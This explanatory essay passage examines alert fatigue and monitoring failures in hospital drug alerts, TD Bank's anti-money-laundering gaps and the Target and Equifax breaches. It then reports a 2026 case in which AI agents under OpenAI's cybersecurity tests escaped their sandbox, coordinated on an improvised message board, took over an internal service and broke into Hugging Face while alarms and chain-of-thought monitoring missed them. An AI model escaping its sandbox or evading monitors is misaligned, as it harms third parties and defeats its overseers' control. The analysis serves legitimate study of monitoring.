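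In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) looked for these effects in the records of 112 primary care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as flu vaccines and diabetes tests, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

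The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and none of the drug alerts, so acceptance of drug alerts had almost no room to fall, and the clearest results are for reminders. The table divides the clinicians at the median of each measure. A repeat is a reminder that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year.

| Measure | Median | Reminders accepted, clinicians below median | Reminders accepted, clinicians above median |
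|---|---|---|---|
| Patients seen a year | 790 | 21.7% | 20.7% |
| Visits a year | 1,357 | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Reminders per visit | 3.2 | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Repeats as a share of reminders | 26% | 25.4% | 17.0% |

Clinicians who saw more patients accepted reminders about as often as those who saw fewer. The number of reminders per visit mattered much more. After adjusting for other factors, Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. If a clinician with three reminders per visit accepted 20% of them, one with four would be expected to accept about 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. These figures compare different clinicians, so they do not prove that a given clinician would accept a larger share of reminders if she received fewer.

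The effect of additional reminders supports the overload explanation, though other evidence is mixed. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, perhaps because their patients took more drugs and had more complex conditions. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relation between the number of alerts and the share overridden. But they also cite a study by Miller and colleagues of alerts about warfarin, a blood thinner, which linked inappropriate overrides to only one factor, the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time.

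The results on repeats fit the learning explanation better. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder about a patient the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, while those who had accepted it overrode 52%. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. A doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together learns nothing from seeing the same warning when renewing the prescription.

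*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports an even larger contrast. The alerts were about painkillers such as ibuprofen, for patients who break these drugs down slowly because of their genes. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only 4% when the patient had not. The overall override rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, so these alerts showed no sign of losing their effect.

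Ancker and colleagues also tested whether repeated exposure alone makes clinicians less likely to accept an alert. They tracked acceptance of six new reminders from the month each was introduced. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, which is less useful late in the season because many patients have already had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders are a small sample, and the clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have formed their habits before the new ones appeared. Embi and Leonard did find a decline with exposure. The response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

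The evidence suggests that clinicians respond to what an alert adds to what they already know about the patient, and that they do this less well when several alerts arrive together. Dismissing a repeated alert is often sensible, but it can become a habit that leads clinicians to dismiss an alert about a serious mistake.

### The 2013 overdose

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease entered a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital for a routine colonoscopy. That evening he was given 38½ tablets of the antibiotic Septra instead of one, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician, investigated the case for his book *The Digital Doctor*.

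Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports that the doctor meant to order one 160-milligram tablet, but an input error in the order turned this into 38.5 tablets. The number on the screen looked right, and the doctor didn't notice that the dose calculation was wrong. The result is consistent with a confusion of units. If software reads 160 milligrams as 160 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, it orders one 160-milligram tablet for each kilogram the patient weighs.

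The software had alerts to prevent such errors, but it did little to distinguish serious mistakes from trivial ones. Colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide on the US government patient-safety agency's website. The doctor confirmed the order. Expressing the dose as a number of tablets would have exposed the mistake immediately.

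The Digital Doctor's chapter *The Pharmacist* explains that a pharmacist had to approve every order before it could reach a nurse. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) reports that the pharmacist in this case was working in a small satellite pharmacy, which the hospital's investigation found to be too busy and prone to distractions. He could have noticed that the dose of a common antibiotic was almost forty times too large, but Seegert reports that he too ignored the alerts, and he approved the order.

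The order for the wrong dose then went to a $7 million robot, which filled it accurately, collecting the tablets and sealing them in barcoded packets. On his blog Rough Type, the writer Nicholas Carr quotes the pharmacist as explaining that the hospital had stopped having pharmacists check the robot's work because the machine was so accurate. Filling an order by hand required someone to look at the quantity, and Carr thinks a pharmacist or technician doing so would almost certainly have noticed the error. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, seven technicians and three or four pharmacists used to do this work at UCSF, while the robots need two technicians at most.

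GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the nurse thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar floor. She scanned the barcode, which confirmed the dose, but the scan could confirm only that the tablets matched the order, not that the order was right. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the tablets. He later became anxious and confused and felt numb, then had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

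More checks of this kind would have done little good, because the robot and the barcode scanner both relied on the mistaken order. The tablets' official packaging and the successful scan made the dose seem more trustworthy to the nurse. Alert fatigue helps explain the doctor's mistake, but Carr attributes the nurse's to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. She had suspected an error but set her doubts aside. If she had felt free to delay the dose and call the pharmacist, she might have prevented the boy's overdose.

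Wachter chose this case because it went badly wrong, so it cannot show how often such errors happen. However, PSNet summarises a study of antibiotic prescriptions for which clinicians had overridden alerts. In many cases, overdoses reached patients and caused symptoms. The researchers used their findings to remove some of the useless alerts.

### Removing and grading alerts

Removing low-value alerts usually lowers the override rate, but a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is paying more attention. At a children's hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts, according to a study that Ancker and colleagues cite. Removing alerts could produce a fall of this size even if pharmacists responded to the remaining alerts exactly as before. Suppose pharmacists override 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that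 they always override. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, and accept the same seven as before.

Sheba Medical Center in Israel tried a larger change, comparing its old rules with MedAware, a commercial program that uses machine learning to flag unusual prescriptions. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that MedAware raised almost 100 times fewer alerts and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. If the second figure is per alert, the total number of changes fell by around 90%. Some of the lost changes may have been unnecessary, but the hospital would have to check patients' records to find out.

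Fear of liability also gives hospitals and software companies a reason to keep poor alerts. PSNet cites a 2016 commentary that found developers reluctant to remove alerts because they feared being sued if a patient then came to harm. In computer security, by contrast, staff tend to add exceptions to rules that annoy them.

Hospitals can also grade alerts by severity, so that only the serious ones interrupt the doctor. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) gives results from a specialist hospital with three levels of alert.

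| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

Reminders made up 42% of the alerts but just over 1% of the interceptions, so the hospital could probably show them less intrusively without losing much. But the alert levels covered different kinds of mistake, so the table does not prove that grading the alerts made doctors respond better to the serious ones.

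Another approach is to give doctors and pharmacists different alerts. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng concluded that this was the most successful way to reduce alert fatigue, according to PSNet. It also means that a doctor and a pharmacist don't both have to dismiss the same irrelevant warning.

### Blocking dangerous orders

Blocking an order changes behaviour more reliably than showing a warning, but it can also stop a patient from getting urgent treatment. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, reported a randomised trial with nearly 2,000 clinicians. In one group, the software blocked orders that combined warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Septra), because the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. To override the block, clinicians had to complete a deliberately inconvenient procedure certifying that the patient needed both drugs. The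 other group had the hospital's existing pharmacist intervention.

The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of alerts in the blocking group and 13.5% in the other. But *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, notes that four patients who needed immediate treatment had clinically important delays. That is a substantial number for only 342 alerts in both groups combined. The measure of success could also count a harmful delay as a desirable response.

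The same review describes another alert, meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery. Surgical infections rose after the hospital introduced it. An alert can therefore do harm even when doctors follow it, if the recommendation is wrong for some patients.

Almost all of the 69 studies in the 2025 review, which covered many kinds of alert, reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit. The evidence for drug interaction alerts is weaker. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, combined seven randomised trials and one cohort study, with 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds of the desired prescribing behaviour but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions. The best estimate was a 14% reduction in the odds of harm,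 but the results were compatible with anything from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. Deaths were too rare to compare reliably, at 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without.

More specific alerts can work better. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* describes a randomised trial of alerts that used patients' laboratory results, which the prescription alone does not contain, to warn pharmacists about unsuitable drugs and doses. Inappropriate prescribing of the drugs covered was 33% with the alerts and 49% without.

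### Mistakes without an opponent

The people in these cases were not trying to make a dangerous order look normal. A doctor who enters the wrong unit may order an absurdly large dose, which a simple upper limit can catch. If a hospital removes an alert, some mistakes may go unnoticed, but doctors will not start making those mistakes on purpose. An intruder who finds an exception in a security rule can deliberately use it to avoid detection.

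Hospitals also have a better chance of discovering what their alerts missed. The boy's symptoms revealed the overdose within hours, and investigators could trace the order through every step. Less obvious harm, such as a bleed days after a drug interaction, is harder to connect to a prescription, but nobody is hiding the connection. An employee stealing opioids, however, has good reason to hide the theft by ordering normal doses for patients who could plausibly need them.

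## Bank transactions: the payments TD Bank did not monitor

Money launderers also try to look ordinary, moving the proceeds of crime through bank accounts until the money looks like the income of a legitimate business. US law requires banks to watch for this, but a large bank handles billions of payments, so it uses software to choose the few that its staff will examine. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, kept most of its customers' payments out of its monitoring software for years. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included money laundering and failing to maintain adequate controls against it.

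### From a payment to a report

Suppose a clothing shop deposits $60,000 in cash in a week and wires almost all of it abroad the next day. The bank's software compares the account's activity with a set of rules, which banks call scenarios. One rule may cover cash deposits above a certain total, and another may cover money that leaves soon after it arrives. If the activity matches a rule, the software raises an alert. An analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as a seasonal sale. If she finds none, she passes the case to more experienced investigators, who may file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces the anti-money-laundering laws.

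A bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more that it has reason to suspect, generally within 30 days of detecting the relevant facts. The money has usually moved by then, so the analysts are auditors who rarely stop a payment, though their work can lead the bank to close an account and the police to open an investigation. Branch staff can also start the process by referring worrying customers to investigators.

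*The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) estimates that analysts dismiss about 70% to 95% of alerts as false and that 2% to 10% lead to a report. Some other alerts lead only to a review of the customer. The share that leads to a report varies by type of business. In a survey by the consultancy EY, it was 14% for alerts about retail customers and 0.2% in capital markets.

Banks call the share of dismissed alerts the false positive rate, but the false alarm rate is probably far lower. Redhead also estimated that fewer than one monitored transaction in 20,000 ends in a report. If each alert concerned a single transaction, the rules would flag at most about one transaction in 400.

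Many of the people behind these figures would benefit if regulators asked for fewer alerts or banks bought better software. The research institute of SWIFT, which runs a payment messaging network for banks, funded the study. Redhead used to work at HSBC and advises companies that sell compliance technology. He drew on interviews, mostly with people in the industry, and on surveys by consultancies that advise banks.

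The figures also count an alert as correct if an analyst thought it worth reporting, which does not prove that anyone laundered money. Banks can learn about fraud they missed when victims call, but launderers do not report themselves, and the police seldom tell banks which reports were useful. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that only about 10% of reports were likely to have immediate investigative value. A bank can therefore measure how many alerts its analysts dismiss, but it cannot directly measure what share of laundering it misses.

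Alerts are also expensive. One specialist told Redhead that handling an alert typically accounts for more than 90% of its cost, so the easiest way to save money is to raise fewer alerts. A former investigator compared the first level of review, where banks often employ new graduates abroad, to drinking from a fire hose. Redhead found that the work can become formulaic and that analysts grow less sensitive to risk over time.

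### What TD Bank left out

In its plea, TD accepted the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* as true. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) has more detail, but TD neither admitted nor denied the findings that go beyond the plea.

After about 2011, TD's software did not monitor domestic automated clearing-house (ACH) payments, most cheques, or transfers between TD accounts. ACH is the US network that carries wages, benefits, bill payments and many transfers made through apps such as Venmo. The table shows the result for January 2018 to April 2024. The figures for monitored payments and the averages are calculated from the totals and percentages TD admitted.

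| | Number of transactions | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not monitored | 14.6 billion (92%) | $18.3 trillion (74%) | about $1,250 |
| Monitored | about 1.3 billion (8%) | about $6.4 trillion (26%) | about $5,000 |

The payments that TD did not monitor were smaller on average, and most were presumably innocent, such as salaries and electricity bills. But they also included higher-risk payments, according to the Department of Justice. The software could not catch any suspicious payments among them, however good its rules were.

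In 2012, TD raised its risk rating for domestic ACH payments to "medium", largely because nobody was monitoring them. Staff proposed new monitoring rules, but an executive rejected them. Another employee tried in 2019 and 2020, also without success. From 2008 onward, the bank never systematically reviewed whether it still made sense to leave these payments unmonitored.

The bank's own reviews could easily have led managers to believe that the gap did not exist. FinCEN found that reviews after 2017 listed ACH payments as covered, although the software examined only international ones. Nobody had tested which payments reached the software. After a regulator identified the gap, TD replied that it had always considered ACH payments low-risk, but it later could not find a record of the analysis behind that judgement.

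### A fixed budget and fewer rules

TD expected each department to keep its budget the same from year to year, a policy it called the "flat cost paradigm". It spent less on US anti-money-laundering work in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, although its profits rose by about 26% over the same period. Most of the cost of handling an alert is staff time, so a fixed budget limited how many alerts the bank could handle. According to FinCEN, the bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018. When a senior executive raised concerns the next year, the global head of anti-money-laundering responded partly by looking for ways to make reviews less rigorous.

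According to the Department of Justice, TD added no monitoring rules between 2014 and late 2022 and removed at least nine. In 2011 it switched off several rules for large cash transactions by businesses, intending to recalibrate them and switch them back on, but they stayed off for eleven years.

Managers applied the same one-sided test to the list of high-risk countries that the software monitored. They approved only changes that did not increase false alarms, so staff could remove countries but not add any. According to FinCEN, adding every country TD considered high-risk to its cash machine rules would have increased monthly alerts by more than 250%. Exceptions to computer security rules tend to build up in the same one-sided way.

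TD's remaining rules still produced too many poor alerts. In 2019, a consultant warned that outdated settings were generating so many that staff could not focus on high-risk customers. One reason may be that TD applied the same dollar thresholds to a Fortune 500 company and a one-person business. A threshold low enough to catch strange activity at a corner shop will flag a large company every day, and raising it to suit the company means missing the activity at the shop. TD could have reduced both false alarms and misses by setting different thresholds for different kinds of customer, but it kept postponing the investment this required.

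### Rules that Zelle payments could hardly trigger

In 2017, TD began offering Zelle, a service for sending money to another person by phone. By 2023, customers had sent or received about 300 million Zelle payments worth more than $75 billion, an average of roughly $250 each. The bank's monitoring software examined no Zelle payments until 2020, when TD added them to two rules designed for wire transfers.

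Those rules raised an alert when a personal account received $10,000 or sent $9,000 within five business days. But TD capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in any 30 days, so a customer would have had to send 90% of the 30-day limit within a week to trigger the second rule. A launderer who sent $2,000 every week would never have triggered it. FinCEN found that TD expected these rules to produce fewer than ten alerts a month.

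In July 2021, executives told the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, that TD was monitoring Zelle with rules. This was true, but the regulator would have needed to know the thresholds to see how little monitoring the rules provided. TD had also considered adding Zelle to its rules on terrorist financing in 2020, but according to FinCEN it abandoned the plan because an analysis predicted too many alerts. TD did not introduce a rule designed for Zelle until February 2023.

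### Testing below the line

A bank can check whether a threshold is too high by investigating activity just below it, which is called below-the-line testing. Suppose a rule raises an alert when a customer deposits more than $10,000 in cash over five days, and 2,000 customers deposited between $8,000 and $10,000. The bank picks 200 of them at random, and analysts investigate each as if the software had raised an alert. If ten should be reported, the rule is probably missing about 100 customers in that range. The bank can then lower the threshold and test the next range down.

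Banks also do above-the-line testing, in which analysts study alerts just over a threshold to see whether the bank could safely raise it. The share of alerts that lead to reports is a poor guide on its own. Suppose a rule produces 1,000 alerts and 50 reports a month, and a higher threshold reduces this to 400 alerts and 36 reports. The bank loses 14 of its 50 reports, even though the share of alerts that lead to reports rises from 5% to 9%. FinCEN found that TD's early adjustments focused on this share and on reducing false alarms.

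FinCEN (2020) found that U.S. Bank, another large bank, had capped the number of alerts its software could raise. In November 2011, the bank did below-the-line testing on a sample just under its limits for raising an alert. Half of the sample needed a report, according to the compliance company Ncontracts, compared with the 2% to 10% that Redhead considers typical of actual alerts. The difference suggests that U.S. Bank had set its limits according to how many alerts its staff could handle. In a complaint, the Department of Justice noted that the bank employed only 32 investigators when it had more than $340 billion in assets.

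By the beginning of 2018, TD had effectively stopped checking transactions below the thresholds of its monitoring rules. From 2018 to 2022 it did this check for only one of about 40 rules. Yet after U.S. Bank settled with prosecutors in February 2018, a senior TD compliance executive told an internal committee that TD, unlike U.S. Bank, checked below the threshold of every rule.

Without these tests, TD could not tell whether a rule produced few alerts because there was little crime to detect or because it was missing crimes. According to FinCEN, a later review of one launderer's network found that six rules had failed to raise alerts because of poor design, including unsuitable thresholds. Regular testing might have exposed some of these faults while the network was still active.

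Below-the-line testing would not have exposed the largest gaps, however, because it finds only activity that comes close to triggering an existing rule. It could not have found anything in ACH payments, which the software did not examine. Even a test of the Zelle rules might have found little, because most customers were probably far below the thresholds. To check payments like these, a bank has to investigate some that no rule came close to flagging, and a random sample must be very large to catch rare crimes.

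### Cash that everyone could see

Da Ying Sze, TD's best-known launderer, made transactions that stood out from routine payments. Between January 2018 and February 2021, he and his associates moved about $474 million through the bank, much of it in cash. On one day in July 2020, he made a $290,000 cash transaction at one branch and a $372,000 one at another, in midtown New York, while the account's owner sat in the background. He gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. One employee replied "oh it 100% is" when a colleague asked how his network's activity could not be money laundering.

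Branch staff often failed to report what they saw, but some sent referrals. The team that received them was understaffed. In August 2020, a manager allowed the team to tell branches to stop sending referrals about certain customers unless their activity changed or continued for more than 60 days. Several employees concluded that the bank had decided to accept the activity.

Unlike most repeated drug warnings, a second referral about Sze's network could contain new information, for example that the network had brought in more cash. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50% to 60% of staff referrals lead to a report, so TD was discouraging what was probably its best source of alerts.

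Internal reports also flagged the network. One from February 2020 showed that two of its companies had bought $8.5 million in official bank cheques, nearly all with cash. Only the executive responsible for US anti-money-laundering compliance received these reports, and she did not read them carefully because she thought other executives were receiving them too.

More alerts alone would not have fixed this. TD eventually reported about 70% of the network's suspicious activity, though it mostly left out Sze himself. The Department of Justice also found that another $168 million passed through accounts belonging to Sze's network and another group after TD had decided to close them. People recognised Sze's crime and the bank failed to act on their warnings, so his case is weak evidence that routine payments hide rare harm.

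The case of a group posing as jewellery dealers is stronger evidence. The group deposited more than $122 million in cash in one account, and the software never raised an alert about it. The business cash rule that TD had switched off in 2011 would have raised about 161 alerts on that account in 13 months, and another 271 on accounts that Sze's network controlled. The group then moved about $120 million to its other TD accounts through internal transfers, which the software did not examine. Branch staff sent two referrals, but TD filed no report until law enforcement contacted it in April 2022.

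FinCEN describes a less conspicuous case involving a supposed heating and air-conditioning company. The company had told TD that its annual sales were at most $500,000, but in nine months more than $3.5 million in suspicious activity passed through its accounts, including over 1,000 payments through services such as Zelle. FinCEN considered the activity a sign of human trafficking, and TD reported it only after law enforcement prompted it to. Tellers can notice a man with bags of cash, but they never see Zelle or ACH payments, so probably nobody examines those payments if the software does not.

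The known cases may also be unrepresentative of the laundering that went through the bank, because investigators are more likely to discover large cash deposits than small electronic transfers. According to FinCEN, TD agreed to have a consultant search its past transactions for activity it should have reported. The consultant may find crimes among the payments that nobody examined, but can also miss launderers whose transactions looked ordinary.

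Sze had tried many banks and told investigators that he used TD for most of his money because it had by far the most permissive policies. A network sending money to Colombia also favored TD and withdrew about 70% of its funds there through TD accounts. TD managers acknowledged in 2019 that safeguards at other banks were driving such customers to TD. Even so, withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

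These launderers were probably responding to what they could see, such as branches that did not insist on proper identification and dozens of cards issued for one account. Nothing in the plea shows that they knew which payments the software did not monitor. But criminals tend to move to wherever the checks are weakest, and they can find the easiest bank by trying several, even if they don't know why it is easiest.

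### Should banks raise fewer alerts?

TD agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $1.43 billion and forfeit $452 million (ABA Banking Journal, 2024), and FinCEN imposed a further penalty of $1.3 billion. US regulators have since moved towards letting banks spend less effort on activity they consider low-risk.

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would define what makes an anti-money-laundering programme effective. Banks would have to direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones. Supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of technical errors. The proposal follows a law that Congress passed to modernise a system it thought was still designed for decades-old technology.

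The comment period closed on 9 June 2026. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the rules as proposals in late October. On 17 November, FinCEN proposed another part of the reform, covering banks' checks on their customers. The FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits, welcomed it as a way to let banks focus on the greatest threats.

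There is a good case for reducing alerts. If analysts dismiss most of them and the police use few of the resulting reports, banks spend a lot for little benefit. With fewer alerts, analysts could investigate each one properly. FinCEN also argues that a more flexible approach would make banks less likely to refuse whole categories of customers, and notes that banks spend private money partly for a public purpose.

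But TD also decided that some payments were not worth attention, and it approved changes because they reduced false alarms. A bank that is allowed to ignore low-risk activity has a financial reason to classify more activity as low-risk, and launderers have a reason to use whatever the bank ignores. Supervisors may also struggle to recognise a systemic failure early. TD's failures were clearly systemic by 2024, but they built up through decisions that could each have looked minor, such as pausing a rule for recalibration or postponing a project for a year.

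A bank can reduce alerts more safely if it first investigates a sample of the activity it plans to stop flagging. This takes much less work than reviewing every alert indefinitely, and it produces evidence that a supervisor can check. But banks may be reluctant to look because they could end up needing many more staff. According to FinCEN, TD's replacement software covered so many more transactions that the bank expected to need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff.

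Banks hope that machine learning will reduce this cost. Redhead describes programs that rank new alerts by how closely they resemble past alerts that analysts reported or dismissed. Some programs close alerts without human review. His interviewees reported fewer low-value alerts, though the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

Such a program also learns from analysts' mistakes. FinCEN found that when TD's software did raise alerts about the supposed jewellery dealers, analysts closed them if the other party's name contained a word such as "jewels", because they assumed it was normal for jewellers to trade with one another. A program trained on those decisions could learn to dismiss the same alerts, and the bank would then record them as false alarms that its staff had not needed to read.

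## Outbound network traffic: breaches and AI tests noticed late

TD Bank's managers chose not to monitor most payments. A company can also miss harmful network traffic unintentionally, because a monitoring device stops working or because staff see an alarm and explain it away. Both happened in large thefts of customer data in the 2010s, and again in 2026, when AI models under test reached real computers on the internet and the models' developers found out weeks or months later.

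### What egress control does

Egress control means deciding which traffic may leave a network. A firewall, a device or program that filters connections, can be set to block any destination not on an approved list. This suits a payroll server that contacts only a bank, a tax office and a software supplier. It is much harder to do for programmers, who visit new sites every day. Even an approved destination may be unsafe, because the storage provider that holds the company's backups also rents space to any paying customer.

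Companies therefore also inspect what their machines send, for example by searching outgoing files for card numbers. Most traffic is encrypted, so the inspection device has to decrypt it, read it and encrypt it again before sending it on. The device needs a valid certificate to do this, a digital credential that expires on a fixed date. Even then, it can't distinguish a file that a thief encrypted beforehand from an encrypted backup by their contents, because both look like random characters.

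A volume limit raises an alarm when a machine sends much more data than usual. Suppose a company's nightly backup varies between 450 and 550 gigabytes, and the alarm goes off at 600. A thief could add a 50-gigabyte customer database to an average night's backup without reaching the limit. Spread over 76 days, the same database would add about 660 megabytes a day, far less than the normal variation between nights.

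A company can make each of these checks stricter, but then more backups, video calls and software updates set off alarms.

### Target: alarms that nobody acted on

In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee reconstructed the theft in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Target's malware detection software raised an alarm early enough to prevent the loss, on 30 November, when the thieves installed the program that would send the data out. It raised more alarms on 2 December, the day the data began to leave.

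Target's security team did not act on these alarms. It had also turned off the software's option to delete malware automatically, as security teams often do to avoid deleting something legitimate. Target learned of the theft on 12 December, when the Department of Justice contacted it, and removed most of the malware three days later.

The thieves sent the data out only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it in the traffic of a busy shopping day. The Senate staff suggested that a list of approved servers for outgoing files could have blocked the transfers. Such a list would not have depended on anyone reading an alarm.

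Target later said that its team had looked at the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. If so, the team reviewed the alarms and misjudged them. The company also pointed out it logged a vast number of technical events every week. The Senate staff relied heavily on press accounts and did not establish how many other alarms the team was handling, so it is hard to tell how careless the decision was.

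In 2025 Prophet Security, which sells AI software for investigating alerts, surveyed 282 security leaders. Their organisations received about 960 alerts a day on average and never investigated about 40% of them. Around six in ten said their team had ignored an alert that later proved critical. Prophet benefits from alarming numbers, but other evidence suggests that loads can be even higher. At the Illinois supercomputing centre, the nine-member team would have had roughly 19 seconds for each alert left after automatic blocking, even if all of them had done nothing else for eight hours.

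Teams skip the kinds of alert that have usually been false, so if an attack raises three alerts of one such kind, the team may well skip them all. If the team instead skipped 40% of its alerts at random, it would miss all three only about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

### Equifax: a monitor that had stopped working

In 2017, thieves stole the personal data of about 148 million people from Equifax, a US credit-reporting company. They were in its systems for 76 days. According to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), they took the data out in small portions over standard encrypted web connections, which made it look like normal traffic.

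Equifax had a device for inspecting this kind of traffic, but the device's certificate had expired. It therefore could not decrypt the traffic, and it let the traffic through uninspected instead of blocking it. On 29 July 2017, staff installed a new certificate and noticed suspicious traffic almost immediately.

Official accounts disagree about how long the device had failed to inspect traffic. The majority staff of the House oversight committee, in *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), said 19 months. GAO, relying on Equifax officials, reported that the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. By either account, inspection had stopped months before the breach began. The House staff also found that Equifax had let at least 324 certificates expire, including 79 on devices that monitored highly important parts of its business.

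Target's staff could have stopped the theft by responding to the alarms they had. More analysts or better training in reading alerts would have made little difference at Equifax, because this device raised no alarm. Equifax's staff needed to find out that the device was no longer inspecting anything.

A little arithmetic shows how much a quiet monitor can tell its owner. Let *b* be the chance that a theft takes place in a given three months, *d* the share of thefts that a working monitor detects, and *w* the chance that the monitor is working. If no real alarm goes off, the remaining chance of a theft is

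*b*(1 − *wd*) / [*b*(1 − *wd*) + (1 − *b*)]

Suppose *b* is 5% and *d* is 90%. If we are certain the monitor is working, three quiet months reduce the chance of a theft from 5% to about 0.5%. If there is an even chance that it has failed, they reduce it only to 2.8%. If we are certain it has failed, the chance is still 5%.

False alarms are useful here because a working monitor on a busy network nearly always produces some. If a monitor averages five independent false alarms a day, the chance of a day with none is less than 1%, and the chance of two such days in a row is about 1 in 22,000. A sudden, complete stop in alarms is therefore good evidence that something has broken, though a manager who has been trying to reduce false alarms may be pleased by it.

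A more direct check is to send a harmless file that should trigger the alarm, say every hour, and alert someone if it doesn't. This tests the machine in the same way that planted test items test screeners. A company can also set an inspection device to block traffic it can't read. With that setting, Equifax would have discovered the expired certificate within hours, but the block would have interrupted its website. Companies often let unreadable traffic through to avoid such interruptions.

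### The signs OpenAI had before July 2026

AI companies test how well new models can break into computers, partly to decide what safeguards the models need before release. The models work as agents, carrying out long series of actions by themselves. The tests are supposed to run in a sandbox, an environment cut off from real systems. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

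OpenAI published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. The table lists the main signs OpenAI reported and what it did about each.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alarm were unaware of the message board or its significance |
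| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, another alarm led responders to an internal service that agents had taken over | OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual activity by internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

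The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the June alarm. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes this as a failure both to notice and to act. The June alarm is the closest parallel to Target. Responders investigated it and correctly traced the activity to a test, but that did not show whether the activity was staying inside the test. Scanning a network looks normal when a test asks an AI to break into computers. TD Bank's analysts made a similar mistake when they assumed that jewellers would naturally trade with one another.

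OpenAI attributes part of the incident to weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings, and does not blame the number of alarms. The people who had seen the agents' messages in May and the leaders who dealt with the July alarm each had part of the information. The incident is more like the TD Bank case, where several employees had noticed Da Ying Sze's cash, than like the case of a screener who has seen too many suitcases.

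OpenAI had software that scanned its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. It ran on most of the company's internal use of coding agents but not on these tests. OpenAI calculated afterwards that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had then stopped the test.

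Hugging Face found the intrusion without OpenAI's help. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model separated security signals from daily noise, and the connection between several signals revealed the break-in. Hugging Face had earlier chances to catch it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several layers of security software produced signals during the attack, but no person or system raised their severity. Many of the stolen passwords and keys were also in the company's logs in disguised form, and a simple search found only a quarter of them.

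### Anthropic's review of its own tests

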